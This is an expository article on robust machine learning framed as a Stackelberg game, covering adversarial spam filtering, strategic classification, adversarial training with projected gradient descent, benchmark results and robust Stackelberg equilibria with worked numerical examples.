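# Robust learning as a Stackelberg game: what it assumes about the attacker's rationality and knowledge of the model

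## Learning as a game in which the model is chosen first

Robust learning is the part of machine learning concerned with building models that keep working when someone alters their inputs to defeat them. Many of its methods treat training as a Stackelberg game, a two-player game in which the leader moves first and the follower sees that move before replying. In the standard example from economics, two firms decide how much to produce, one before the other. In robust learning, the leader trains the model and the follower tries to get past it, so the leader looks for the model that will do best after the follower replies. How far anyone can trust a model chosen this way depends on whether the follower replies well and has really seen the model.

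Ordinary machine learning assumes that the examples a model is used on come from the same source as the examples it was trained on. Spam breaks this assumption because spammers write with the current filter in mind. Early filters did well until spammers learned to pad their messages with innocent words and break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. When the filters were adapted to these tricks, spammers switched to others. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that methods for tracking drift in data do not cover this case, because they let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier.

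Dalvi and colleagues trained a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence word by word, on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. It missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the added words missed 93, though the simulated spammer behaved exactly as its designers had assumed.

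*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the general problem, of which Stackelberg games are one case. In its notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that a model with parameters θ receives after deployment. D(θ) can change even if nobody is hostile. For example, a navigation app that sends every driver down the fastest road makes that road slow. In a game, the data change because a player changes them to further its own aims. If the learner knows those aims, it can work out D(θ) before deployment instead of waiting to observe it.

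The learner moves first by committing to a predictive model, which it cannot change after the attacker moves. The attacker then chooses inputs. The attacker's best response is the reply with the highest gain against that model, after subtracting the resources needed to make it. A threat set is the collection of attacks that an analysis permits, such as all changes to an image below a given size, or the addition of up to 20 words to an email. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the learner's best commitment given that the attacker will best-respond to it.

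In the earlier game of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer replies to a filter that takes no account of spammers, and the filter's designer then adapts to that reply, with each side moving once. Later authors often list this model among zero-sum games, although it gives each side its own gains and costs. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) had the learner commit to a model first, anticipating the attacker's reply. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) applied the same order of moves to people who want a favourable decision from a school or a lender.

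### The Stackelberg prediction game

Brückner and Scheffer start from n past messages. Message $x_i$ has a label $y_i$, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A fixed map φ turns each message into a vector of numbers, the filter's weights w turn that vector into a score $f_w(x_i)=w^\top\phi(x_i)$, and a positive score means spam. The learner chooses w. The attacker then replaces every $x_i$ with an altered message $\dot x_i$, and the altered collection $\dot D$ stands in for the mail of the future. Each player has a cost to minimise, $C_L$ for the learner and $C_A$ for the attacker:

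$$C_L(w,\dot D)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{L,i}\,\ell_L\big(f_w(\dot x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\|w\|^2$$

$$C_A(w,\dot D)=\sum_{i=1}^n c_{A,i}\,\ell_A\big(f_w(\dot x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{\rho_A}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{2}\|\phi(\dot x_i)-\phi(x_i)\|^2$$

The functions $\ell_L$ and $\ell_A$ give each side's loss as a function of a message's score, and the constants c weight the messages by importance. The learner's last term penalises large weights, a common way to limit overfitting. The attacker's last term penalises changes to messages. It is half the squared distance between the new message and the old one in feature space, averaged over all messages and multiplied by $\rho_A$. The set-up allows the spammer to send any message, but larger changes incur a larger penalty.

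The simplest case in the paper shows what a best response looks like. Let the attacker's loss be the score itself, since a high score means that the message will probably not arrive, and give all messages equal weight. Setting the derivative of $C_A$ to zero yields

$$\phi(\dot x_i)=\phi(x_i)-\frac{w}{\rho_A}.$$

The attacker moves every message in the direction opposite the filter's weight vector, which lowers every score by $\|w\|^2/\rho_A$. A learner who knows this can compensate in advance by requiring a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail. The learner also has a new reason to keep the weights small, because larger weights let the attacker lower the scores further.

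For other attackers the learner faces a problem on two levels:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\dot D\in R(w)} C_L(w,\dot D),\qquad R(w)=\arg\min_{\dot D} C_A(w,\dot D).$$

For each candidate w, R(w) is the set of replies that minimize the attacker's loss. If there are several, the learner assumes the attacker will choose the one that hurts the learner most. The learner then picks the w that gives it the smallest resulting loss. Such problems are hard in general, and Brückner and Scheffer solve a special case in which the attacker's loss is smooth and convex and the attacker can choose any point in feature space. Even then, standard solvers guarantee only a filter that no small adjustment would improve.

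*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast solver for a version of the game in which both sides have squared losses and the attacker wants the model to predict a particular number z. After the attacker's best response, the model's prediction is a weighted average of z and its prediction on the honest input. The weight on z grows with the size of w and shrinks as the penalty for changing the input rises. The learner can find the global optimum in this version, so any remaining weakness comes from the assumptions about the attacker, not from the computation.

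Brückner and Scheffer write that the optimality of the equilibrium "rests on the assumption" that the attacker acts rationally, by which they mean choosing a change that minimises $C_A$ given the disclosed w. In their conclusion, they recommend the Stackelberg solution over a worst-case strategy when the learner can expect the attacker to behave rationally in this sense.

The recommendation depends on whether the attacker's and learner's interests are exactly opposed or merely conflict. Much of the work before 2011 assumed they were exactly opposed, or zero-sum, meaning that the attacker's gain equals the learner's loss. Brückner and Scheffer object that a fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, which is not the exact opposite of a mail provider's goal of catching spam without blocking real mail. A learner that assumes a zero-sum game may give up accuracy to stop attacks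 that no profit-seeking spammer would make.

Their experiments give this some support. They trained filters on small samples of the oldest messages in four email collections and tested them on the later messages in date order. Across all comparisons, the Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss for the attacker did significantly better than its zero-sum counterpart 48 times and worse 9 times. Against an ordinary support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores the attacker, the count was 69 to 6. Against a filter from a game in which both sides move at once, it was only 16 to 14. On a collection that covered just a few months, most methods performed about equally, which is consistent with the spam having had little time to change. But the test messages were historical, and their senders were not responding to the filters under test. The results therefore show that anticipating change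 helps, but they are much weaker evidence on whether spammers best-respond.

### When the followers are people seeking a decision

Hardt and colleagues call the learner Jury and the follower Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). Contestant has true features x, may present different features y at a cost c(x, y), and receives f(y) − c(x, y). Jury wants the decision on the presented features to match the correct decision on the true ones. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant, so Contestant changes features only if some accepted y costs less than 2 to reach. These gains and costs determine the threat set, so it does not have to be specified separately.

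Their example is a school that has noticed that pupils from homes with many books do well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right decision is to admit children from homes with more than 100 books, and that each book costs 0.05 on the scale of the payoffs. A family will then buy up to 39 books to get a place, since 40 would cost 2, which is all that a place is worth. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, families far below it can buy enough books to get in. If it publishes a cutoff of 140, a family with 101 books buys 39 more and gets a place, while a family with 100 buys none. The school then makes no mistakes, provided that every family responds as predicted. But a family with 120 books that doesn't buy more loses a place it should have had.

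In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017) raise the same worry about spam, that the optimal filter may be accurate only if honest senders also rework their messages to get past it. In their model, only the spammers manipulate. The choice matters more in strategic classification than in spam filtering, since many of the followers deserve the decision they want. Hardt and colleagues therefore reject the zero-sum assumption, since both sides benefit when a good college admits a good student.

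### Five assumptions

The spam filter and the school rely on the same five assumptions, which can fail separately.

1. The learner cannot change the model after the attacker has moved. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, requires the commitment to be absolute. A mail provider that retrains its filter every night satisfies this only between updates.

2. The attacker observes the model. Brückner and Scheffer's reason for assuming it is that a spammer can probe a filter. Hardt and colleagues add that information about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often infer it from the decisions. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, is more sceptical. She traces the assumption to a convention of the Stackelberg literature, in which the leader announces a strategy, and says that people seldom have full information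 about the rules that decide their cases.

3. The attacker best-responds. The vast majority of the work in Podimata's survey assumes this. Dalvi and colleagues had already called optimal play by the opponent highly unrealistic in spam filtering, and they left attackers who act suboptimally to future work.

4. The learner knows the attacker's gains and costs. Dong and colleagues observe that both Brückner and Scheffer and Hardt and colleagues need this, because nobody can compute a best response to unknown aims. Their own learner does without it by deploying one classifier after another and watching what comes back. Hardt and colleagues keep the assumption but test how much an error in it matters. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, their method still beat a standard classifier when their cost function was only roughly right.

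5. Ties are broken in a stated way. An attacker with two equally good replies may pick the one that is better or worse for the learner, and the equilibrium is "strong" if the analysis assumes the better and "weak" if it assumes the worse. Brückner and Scheffer assume the worse, while Hardt and colleagues have an indifferent Contestant stay put.

The rule for ties makes no difference in the case that Brückner and Scheffer solve. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) explain in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* that the squared penalty for changing messages leaves the attacker with a single best reply in feature space, so no ties arise. They drop the conditions that guarantee this and report better predictions on later spam and fake reviews. But they also change how the attacker produces messages, so the improvement cannot be attributed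 to the treatment of ties alone.

That the attacker sees the model and that the attacker responds well to it are separate assumptions. They are easy to confuse because, if either fails, the learner faces inputs that the calculation did not predict. A spammer with a complete copy of the filter may still choose a poor message out of habit or haste. Another spammer may work out the perfect message for a filter that the provider replaced last week.

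### The two-filter game

A small game shows how much can depend on these assumptions. A mail provider deploys either filter A or filter B, and a spammer then sends either plain or disguised spam. Each cell gives the learner's loss followed by the attacker's gain, using invented numbers.

| | Plain spam | Disguised spam |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 3 / 5 | 10 / 4.9 |
| Filter B | 2 / 1 | 5 / 3 |

Filter A lets a fair amount of plain spam through, so the spammer has little reason to disguise it, but the filter performs very badly on disguised spam. Filter B is better by any ordinary test, with a loss of 2 instead of Filter A's 3 on plain spam, and 5 instead of 10 on disguised spam.

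The Stackelberg equilibrium follows from the spammer's best response to each filter. Against A, the spammer gets 5 from plain spam and 4.9 from disguised spam, so it sends plain spam and the learner loses 3. Against B, the spammer gets 1 from plain spam and 3 from disguised spam, so it sends disguised spam and the learner loses 5. The learner therefore commits to A, even though A does worse than B against each fixed kind of spam.

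Conitzer discusses a game with the same structure. One of the leader's two actions gives a lower payoff than the other whatever the follower does, yet committing to it raises the leader's payoff from 1 to 2 because it changes the follower's best response. With Filter A, the learner likewise accepts a somewhat higher loss on plain spam, but the spammer then has no reason to send anything else.

All of this depends on the spammer seeing the filter. If the spammer has to choose between plain and disguised spam without seeing it, switching from A to B doesn't change the spam, and it lowers the provider's loss by 1 if the spam is plain and by 5 if it is disguised. Announcing that it will use A is not enough for the provider either. Conitzer points out that in his own game, a leader who has only stated an intention would gain by going back on it, and the follower knows this. Here the provider could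 announce A, wait for the plain spam and quietly switch to B, which would cut its loss from 3 to 2. A spammer who expects the switch sends disguised spam from the start, and the provider ends up with B and a loss of 5.

Routine retraining leads to the same place without any deceit. A provider that starts with A collects plain spam, and on plain spam B is the better filter, so the next version is B. The spammer starts to disguise. On disguised spam B is again the better filter, and the provider keeps it. In the terms that Kehrenberg and colleagues use, B is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best model for the data it brings about, while A is performatively optimal, meaning that it has the lowest loss once the data have reacted. The provider's own records would never recommend A. (Retraining need not settle down at all. When Dalvi and colleagues let their spammer and their filter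 take turns, the filter's performance swung between two levels, because the words that hid spam in one round gave it away in the next.)

The result also requires the spammer to choose its best reply exactly. Against filter A, both of the spammer's options gain it about 5, with a difference of 0.1 between them. A spammer who misjudges that difference, or does not care about it, sends disguised spam and raises the learner's loss from 3 to 10. Filter B does not carry this risk, because the spammer's best reply to it is also the one that hurts the learner most. A mistake there would lower the learner's loss from 5 to 2.

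The same 0.1 makes this a game in which the players' interests differ but are not exactly opposed. The spammer sends plain spam against filter A because the disguise is not quite worth the effort, and this spares the learner a loss of 7. If the spammer's gain were equal to the learner's loss, the spammer would send disguised spam to either filter, and the learner would do better to deploy B.

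## When the attacker's interests are exactly opposed to the learner's

A mail provider that deploys filter B because the spammer might send the most harmful message to either filter is using worst-case training, or minimax training. It finds the largest loss that each model could suffer from the permitted attacks and picks the model for which this loss is smallest. For a model with parameters θ, the problem is

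$$\min_\theta\ \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here x is an honest input, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change to the input, S is the threat set, L is the learner's loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over honest inputs. The idea goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work around 1940. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the formula to train neural networks. Its method, adversarial training, is now the standard example of the approach.

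The formula describes a Stackelberg game in which the attacker gains exactly what the learner loses. Brückner and Scheffer obtain it from their own game by making the attacker's loss the negative of the learner's. The attacker's problem then splits into a separate maximisation for each message, and a limit on how far each message may move can replace the penalty for moving it. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) proves that this game has an equilibrium for neural networks of a given width and depth, and that the equilibrium network is the one that adversarial training aims for. The order of moves matters to this result. Earlier authors mostly had both sides move at once, and had to let the players randomise to prove that an equilibrium existed.

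### A bound that holds for every attacker

The attacker in the formula wants only to raise the learner's loss, sees the model and responds optimally. Few real attackers are like this, but the learner's bound holds whether or not they are.

Take any model θ, and let the attacker be any rule a that assigns a permitted change a(x, y) to each example. The rule may come from careful calculation, from habit, from a copy of last week's model or from the toss of a coin. Since a(x, y) lies in S, every example satisfies

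$$L(\theta,x+a(x,y),y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

Averaging both sides over the examples gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+a(x,y),y)\big]\ \le\ \rho(\theta).$$

If the attacker randomises, the first inequality holds for every outcome and therefore also on average. The only thing the proof assumes about the attacker is that its changes stay inside the threat set.

The attacker's rationality and knowledge affect only whether the bound is tight. The learner does better than the bound unless the attacker finds a most harmful change for practically every example. That takes skill, good knowledge of the model and a reason to do harm, or else a great deal of luck.

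The learner doesn't need to know the attacker's aims either. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) considers attackers who profit from some errors and not from others, such as a vandal who wants cars to read a stop sign as a yield sign. It shows that worst-case training amounts to defending against the worst possible gain function, which rewards every error equally. How the attacker breaks ties also makes no difference, because when interests are exactly opposed, two replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the learner. The strong and weak equilibria therefore have the same value.

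In the two-filter game, the largest loss is 10 with filter A and 5 with filter B, so worst-case training selects B. B never costs more than 5 whatever the attacker does, and a spammer who tosses a coin between plain and disguised spam costs the learner only 3.5 on average. The provider pays for this protection when the spammer is perfectly rational and fully informed, since A would then have cost it only 3. (A learner that allows for larger and larger errors by the spammer also ends up with B, and a learner that picks its model at random can sometimes lower the worst case further, though not in this game, where B is the better filter against both kinds of spam.)

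### Adversarial training

For a neural network, nobody can compute the inner maximum by checking every permitted change. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss responds to each pixel. The attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π then caps each pixel's total change at a set limit. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the limit was 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and training used seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point. After these steps, the learner updates its parameters on the altered image as if it were an ordinary training example, and repeats the attack on the next image with the updated model.

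Danskin's theorem justifies the update for smooth functions by showing that following the gradient of the loss at the input where the maximum occurs is enough to reduce that maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are not smooth in the required sense and that PGD finds only an approximate maximum. They trust PGD because, when they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered closely without outliers. Other gradient-based attacks would therefore probably do little better, but the experiment can't rule out a rare and much more harmful change that gradients do not lead to.

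The bound is also loose for attackers who know less, as their results show. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% when the attacker ran 20 steps of PGD on the network itself. When the attacker had to prepare the images on an independently trained copy, accuracy was at least 64.2%. When that copy had gone through ordinary training only, accuracy was at least 85.6%, almost the same as on unaltered images.

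Ehrenberg and colleagues found similar slack when they varied what the attacker wanted. Their adversarially trained network was 45.5% accurate against an attacker who gained from any error. Against attackers with a single target for each class, such as getting every dog labelled as a truck, average accuracy rose to 69.9%, ranging from 59.8% to 77.3% depending on the targets. These attackers saw the network and attacked it as well as they could, so the slack came entirely from their aims.

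### What the bound still assumes

The proof assumes that the threat set includes the real attacks, that the learner has found the inner maximum or an upper bound on it, and that the loss measures what the learner cares about. With these, it needs no assumptions about the attacker's rationality or knowledge of the model.

The threat set is the easiest to get wrong. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The network kept 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried within that limit, but its accuracy fell sharply once the changes were slightly larger. Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can identify. Filter B's guarantee of 5 is also limited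 to its threat set, which covers plain and disguised spam, so it doesn't protect the provider if spammers start putting their text inside pictures.

The formula also assumes that the attacker can alter the examples that arrive but can't change how often each one occurs. Suppose a network withstands every permitted change to 74 images out of 100. An attacker who finds one of the other 26 and submits the altered version a thousand times will succeed every time. The bound on the average loss still holds for the original mix of images, but it doesn't cover the mix that the attacker submits.

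The learner has to compute the inner maximum, and any attack it tries gives a loss that is at most the true maximum, so weak attacks overstate robustness. The consequences can be severe in training, as with FreeAT, a method that saves computation on the attack step. In the CIFAR-10 tests of *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), FreeAT had 40.23% accuracy under a strong attack when the perturbation limit was 8/255, compared with 46.95% for training with ten steps of PGD. At a limit of 16/255, FreeAT fell to 0%, while training with PGD kept 22.29%. The FreeAT networks had learned to resist the attacks used in training, but the same threat set contained much stronger ones.

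A certificate avoids this problem by proving an upper limit on the damage instead of searching for the worst attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes a small network from 2020 with a certificate for 32.24% of the test images, meaning that no permitted change can make the network misclassify them. The strongest known attack leaves the network with 32.64% accuracy, so its true worst-case accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The networks at the top of the leaderboard have no such certificate, and their robust accuracies are measured against the attacks tried so far. In one case, a stronger attack lowered the reported robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%.

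The choice of loss matters because the learner cares about errors, while training usually relies on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy changes smoothly, which gives useful gradients, but Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, show that an attacker who maximises it can miss a change that would cause an error. To put numbers into their example, suppose there are ten classes and the attacker has two possible changes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 11%, one wrong class 9% and the other eight 10% each. The prediction is still right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. The second gives the correct class 49% and a single wrong class 51%. The prediction is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy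 therefore picks the first change and causes no error.

Using cross-entropy in this way can still give a guarantee about errors if the learner really has found the maximum, so Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that it voids every such guarantee. A cross-entropy below 0.69 means that the correct class has a probability above one half, so if the largest cross-entropy for an image is below that figure, no permitted change can cause an error. In the example the largest value is 2.21, which proves nothing either way. The bound can therefore be far too loose, and the attacks used in training may not be the ones that cause errors.

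To fix this, Robey and colleagues give the two players different formulas. The attacker maximises the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class beats the correct one, which is positive exactly when the model errs, while the learner still minimises cross-entropy. They call this a non-zero-sum game, although the attacker still wants errors and the learner wants to avoid them. Their attack matched the best existing collection of attacks on leading CIFAR-10 models, and their training method reached about the same robustness as standard adversarial training.

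Counting errors can mislead when an attack changes what an image appears to show. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people images altered to fool their best network. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels because they now look like something else. The benchmark still counts those labels as correct, so a network that agreed with human viewers would score only about 90%.

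### What the pessimism costs

RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also records the results of stronger attacks where they exist. The CIFAR figures in this table are from April 2026. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten. The ImageNet figures are from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) and are for one robust network on 1,000 larger photographs.

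| Images and limit per pixel | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Original adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top of the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Top of the leaderboard | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | One robust network | 79.1% | 53.1% |

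Robust networks now lose less accuracy on unaltered images, but they need more computation to train. The best robust CIFAR-10 network is only about one point less accurate on these images than the ordinary one, but it is a much larger model, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Each step of their training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step because it includes an attack. They estimate that even with unlimited training images, matching human accuracy under attack would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

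*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because no figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points, and the other two barely change. The newest networks in the comparison, from 2024, do better than the early ones.

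Ehrenberg and colleagues measured the accuracy lost to adversarial training, using the standard ResNet-18 network design throughout. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 93.1% with ordinary training and 79.8% with adversarial training. Under attack, it was 0.0% with ordinary training and 45.5% with adversarial training. If every error counts equally and attackers are as capable as those in this test, adversarial training produces fewer errors once attackers alter more than about 23% of the inputs. The same calculation for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and the best robust one in the table gives a threshold of about 1.5%, ignoring the resources needed for training.

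A learner that knows something about the attacker's aims can avoid part of this loss. Ehrenberg and colleagues also trained a network for attackers who gain only when it confuses animals with vehicles. Against such attackers it scored 73.4%, compared with 67.4% for the adversarially trained network, and it also did better on unaltered images, at 85.1% against 79.8%. When the assumption was wrong and the attacker gained from any error, however, it scored only 33.4%, compared with 45.5%. Training for attackers who gain only from confusions within a group, such as a dog taken for a cat, helped less. It improved accuracy against those attackers by 3 points and slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

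### The spam experiment of 2011

Brückner and Scheffer similarly compared two spam filters on real email: a worst-case filter and the Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss, which gives the attacker its own aims. They used four collections of about 75,000 to 170,000 messages each, which came from a mail provider, public mailing lists with spam added, their own mailboxes and a public test set.

In each collection they set aside the 4,000 oldest messages for training. They trained every method on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from these, and repeated this 20 times with new draws. They set each method's parameters using only the training messages, so later spam did not influence the filters. They divided the remaining messages into 20 consecutive periods and scored each filter on every period by the F-measure, which combines the share of spam that a filter catches with the share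 of the messages it flags that are spam.

With 20 periods in each of four collections, any two methods can be compared 80 times. The Stackelberg filter beat the worst-case filter 48 times and lost 9 times, with no clear winner in the other 23 comparisons. The worst-case filter still did better than methods that ignore the attacker. It beat an ordinary support vector machine 50 times and lost 8 times, and it beat logistic regression, another standard classifier, 29 times without a loss.

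One likely reason for the worst-case filter's poor performance is that the model treats all senders, including legitimate ones, as a single player. If that player's interests are exactly opposed to the filter's, it wants spam delivered and legitimate mail blocked, so the filter has to prepare for honest senders who sabotage their own messages. With the logistic loss, every sender wants its mail delivered. Brückner and Scheffer found that, at the weakest penalty for changes, the model with logistic loss predicts that the sender adds or deletes about 32 words in an average spam message and only 3 in a legitimate one.

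The choice of threat set also seems to matter. A second worst-case method in the experiment assumes that the attacker rescales a message's features instead of moving the message freely in feature space. The Stackelberg filter beat this method only 30 times to 18. Some of its 48 wins over the first method may therefore be due more to a poorly chosen threat set than to the assumption of exactly opposed interests.

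A worst-case filter gives up some accuracy to protect against attacks that may never occur. It should therefore do worse on the mail in these archives, because the senders were not adapting to the filters under test. The archives can't show how much that protection would have helped against senders who did adapt.

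## Attackers who reply almost optimally

Filter A suits a provider whose spammer always finds the best reply, and filter B suits one whose spammer might do anything. Real spammers probably fall between these cases. They don't pick their messages at random, but few of them will work out which of two options pays 2% more. A learner can prepare for such attackers by assuming only that their reply is close to optimal and choosing the model with the best worst-case result against such replies.

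An attacker's small mistakes can hurt the learner only when the attacker's gain differs from the learner's loss. If the two were equal, a mistake that lowered the attacker's gain by 0.1 would also lower the learner's loss by 0.1. In the two-filter game, the same mistake against filter A raises the provider's loss from 3 to 10.

### Breaking ties

The danger is greatest when the provider randomises. Suppose it runs filter A with probability p and filter B otherwise, and the spammer knows p but not which filter will check a given message. Plain spam then gains the spammer 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p on average, and disguised spam gains 4.9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 1.9p. Plain spam is better by 2.1p − 2, which is positive when p is above 20/21. The provider loses 2 + p when the spam is plain, so it chooses the smallest p that keeps plain spam a best reply, which is 20/21, where the spammer is indifferent.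 The provider then loses 2.95 if the spammer sends plain spam, slightly less than with A alone, but 9.76 if the spammer sends disguised spam.

Let q be a commitment, possibly a random one, and r a reply. L(q, r) is the learner's average loss, G(q, r) is the attacker's average gain, and BR(q) is the set of best replies to q. The strong and weak equilibria solve different problems:

$$\text{strong: } \min_q\ \min_{r\in BR(q)} L(q,r)\qquad\qquad \text{weak: } \min_q\ \max_{r\in BR(q)} L(q,r)$$

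Optimisation theorists call these the optimistic and pessimistic solutions, and *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) applies the terms to games between a defender and an attacker. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, find the optimistic version reasonable when there is only one follower, since an indifferent follower loses nothing by choosing what the leader prefers. Brückner and Scheffer's pessimistic rule fits a spammer better, since a spammer has no reason to help the mail provider.

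Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* that the disagreement usually matters little when the attacker is exactly rational, because the learner can change its commitment slightly so that the reply it wants becomes the only best one. With p = 0.96, plain spam is better for the attacker by 0.016 and the provider loses 2.96, which is less than 0.01 more than it would lose at the tie if the attacker chose plain spam. This game has no weak equilibrium, because for any p above 20/21 the provider does better with a slightly smaller p that is still above 20/21, while at 20/21 itself, with the tie broken against it, the provider loses 9.76.

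This remedy requires a commitment that separates the tied replies, and Gan and colleagues give a minimal example where none exists. The leader has a single action, and the follower has two equally good replies, one worth 1 to the leader and the other worth 0. In the strong equilibrium the leader gets 1, but the leader has no way to guarantee that payoff.

### Replies within δ of the best

A margin of 0.016 settles a tie, but it doesn't protect the provider from a spammer who misjudges the gains by 0.02. Gan and colleagues therefore enlarge the set of replies that the learner prepares for. For a number δ > 0, the δ-optimal responses to q are

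$$BR_\delta(q)=\{\,r:\ G(q,r)>\max_{r'}G(q,r')-\delta\,\}.$$

These are the replies that cost the attacker less than δ compared with the best response. The robust Stackelberg equilibrium is the learner's best commitment if the attacker picks the most harmful of them:

$$V(\delta)=\min_q\ \max_{r\in BR_\delta(q)}L(q,r).$$

Other models assign each mistake a probability, which requires knowledge of how attackers behave. Here the learner only has to specify δ. The attacker may reason badly, misperceive the learner's model or have aims slightly different from those the learner assumed, as long as the reply's payoff, as the learner calculates it, is less than δ below the best possible.

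The definition leaves out replies that are exactly δ worse for the attacker than the best reply, because an equilibrium may not exist if they are included. In the two-filter game with δ = 0.05, the provider rules out disguised spam by making plain spam better for the attacker by at least 0.05, and the smallest p that does so is 41/42. If the set also contained replies exactly 0.05 worse than the best, the margin would have to be larger than 0.05. The provider could then always improve by moving p closer to 41/42 but could not use 41/42 itself, so no commitment would be best. Gan and colleagues prove that, with the strict inequality, an equilibrium exists in every game with finitely many actions.

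How much the defender gives up for robustness depends on a property of the game called the inducibility gap, written Δ. It is the largest number such that, for every reply, some commitment by the defender makes that reply the attacker's best by a margin of at least Δ. In the two-filter game, the provider can make disguised spam best by a margin of 2, by running B alone, and plain spam best by at most 0.1, by running A alone. Δ is the smaller of these margins, 0.1.

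Their main theorem concerns games with all losses and gains scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If δ is smaller than Δ, the robust loss satisfies

$$V_{\text{strong}}\ \le\ V(\delta)\ \le\ V_{\text{strong}}+\frac{\delta}{\Delta},$$

where $V_{\text{strong}}$ is the loss in the strong equilibrium. As δ grows, V(δ) can only rise, and it never exceeds the worst-case value, which the learner can secure against any attacker at all. Once δ is so large that every reply counts as good enough, V(δ) equals that value.

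The proof mixes two commitments. Let q* be the strong equilibrium commitment and r* the reply the learner hopes for. By the definition of Δ, there is another commitment q′ under which r* is the attacker's best reply by at least Δ. The learner uses q′ with probability δ/Δ and q* the rest of the time. Since r* is at least as good for the attacker as any other reply under q*, its average gain from r* is higher than from any other reply by at least (δ/Δ) × Δ = δ, so r* is the only δ-optimal response. Mixing adds to the learner's loss only when it uses q′, which happens with probability δ/Δ, and the extra loss is then at most 1.

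In the two-filter game, q* runs A with probability 20/21, and q′ always runs A. For δ = 0.05, the recipe mixes them equally, so A runs with probability 41/42, which is also the exact optimum.

| Commitment | Advantage of plain spam to the spammer | Learner's loss, plain spam | Learner's loss, disguised spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with probability 20/21 | 0 | 2.95 | 9.76 |
| A with probability 41/42 | 0.05 | 2.98 | 9.88 |
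| A always | 0.1 | 3 | 10 |
| B always | −2 | 2 | 5 |

As δ rises from 0 to 0.1, the robust loss rises from 2.95 to 3, far less than the theorem allows. The provider's losses span a range of 8, so when δ is half of Δ, the bound permits an increase of 4, but the true increase is 0.02. The bound is loose because the proof assumes that q′ may be as bad as any commitment, whereas filter A is nearly as good as the optimum.

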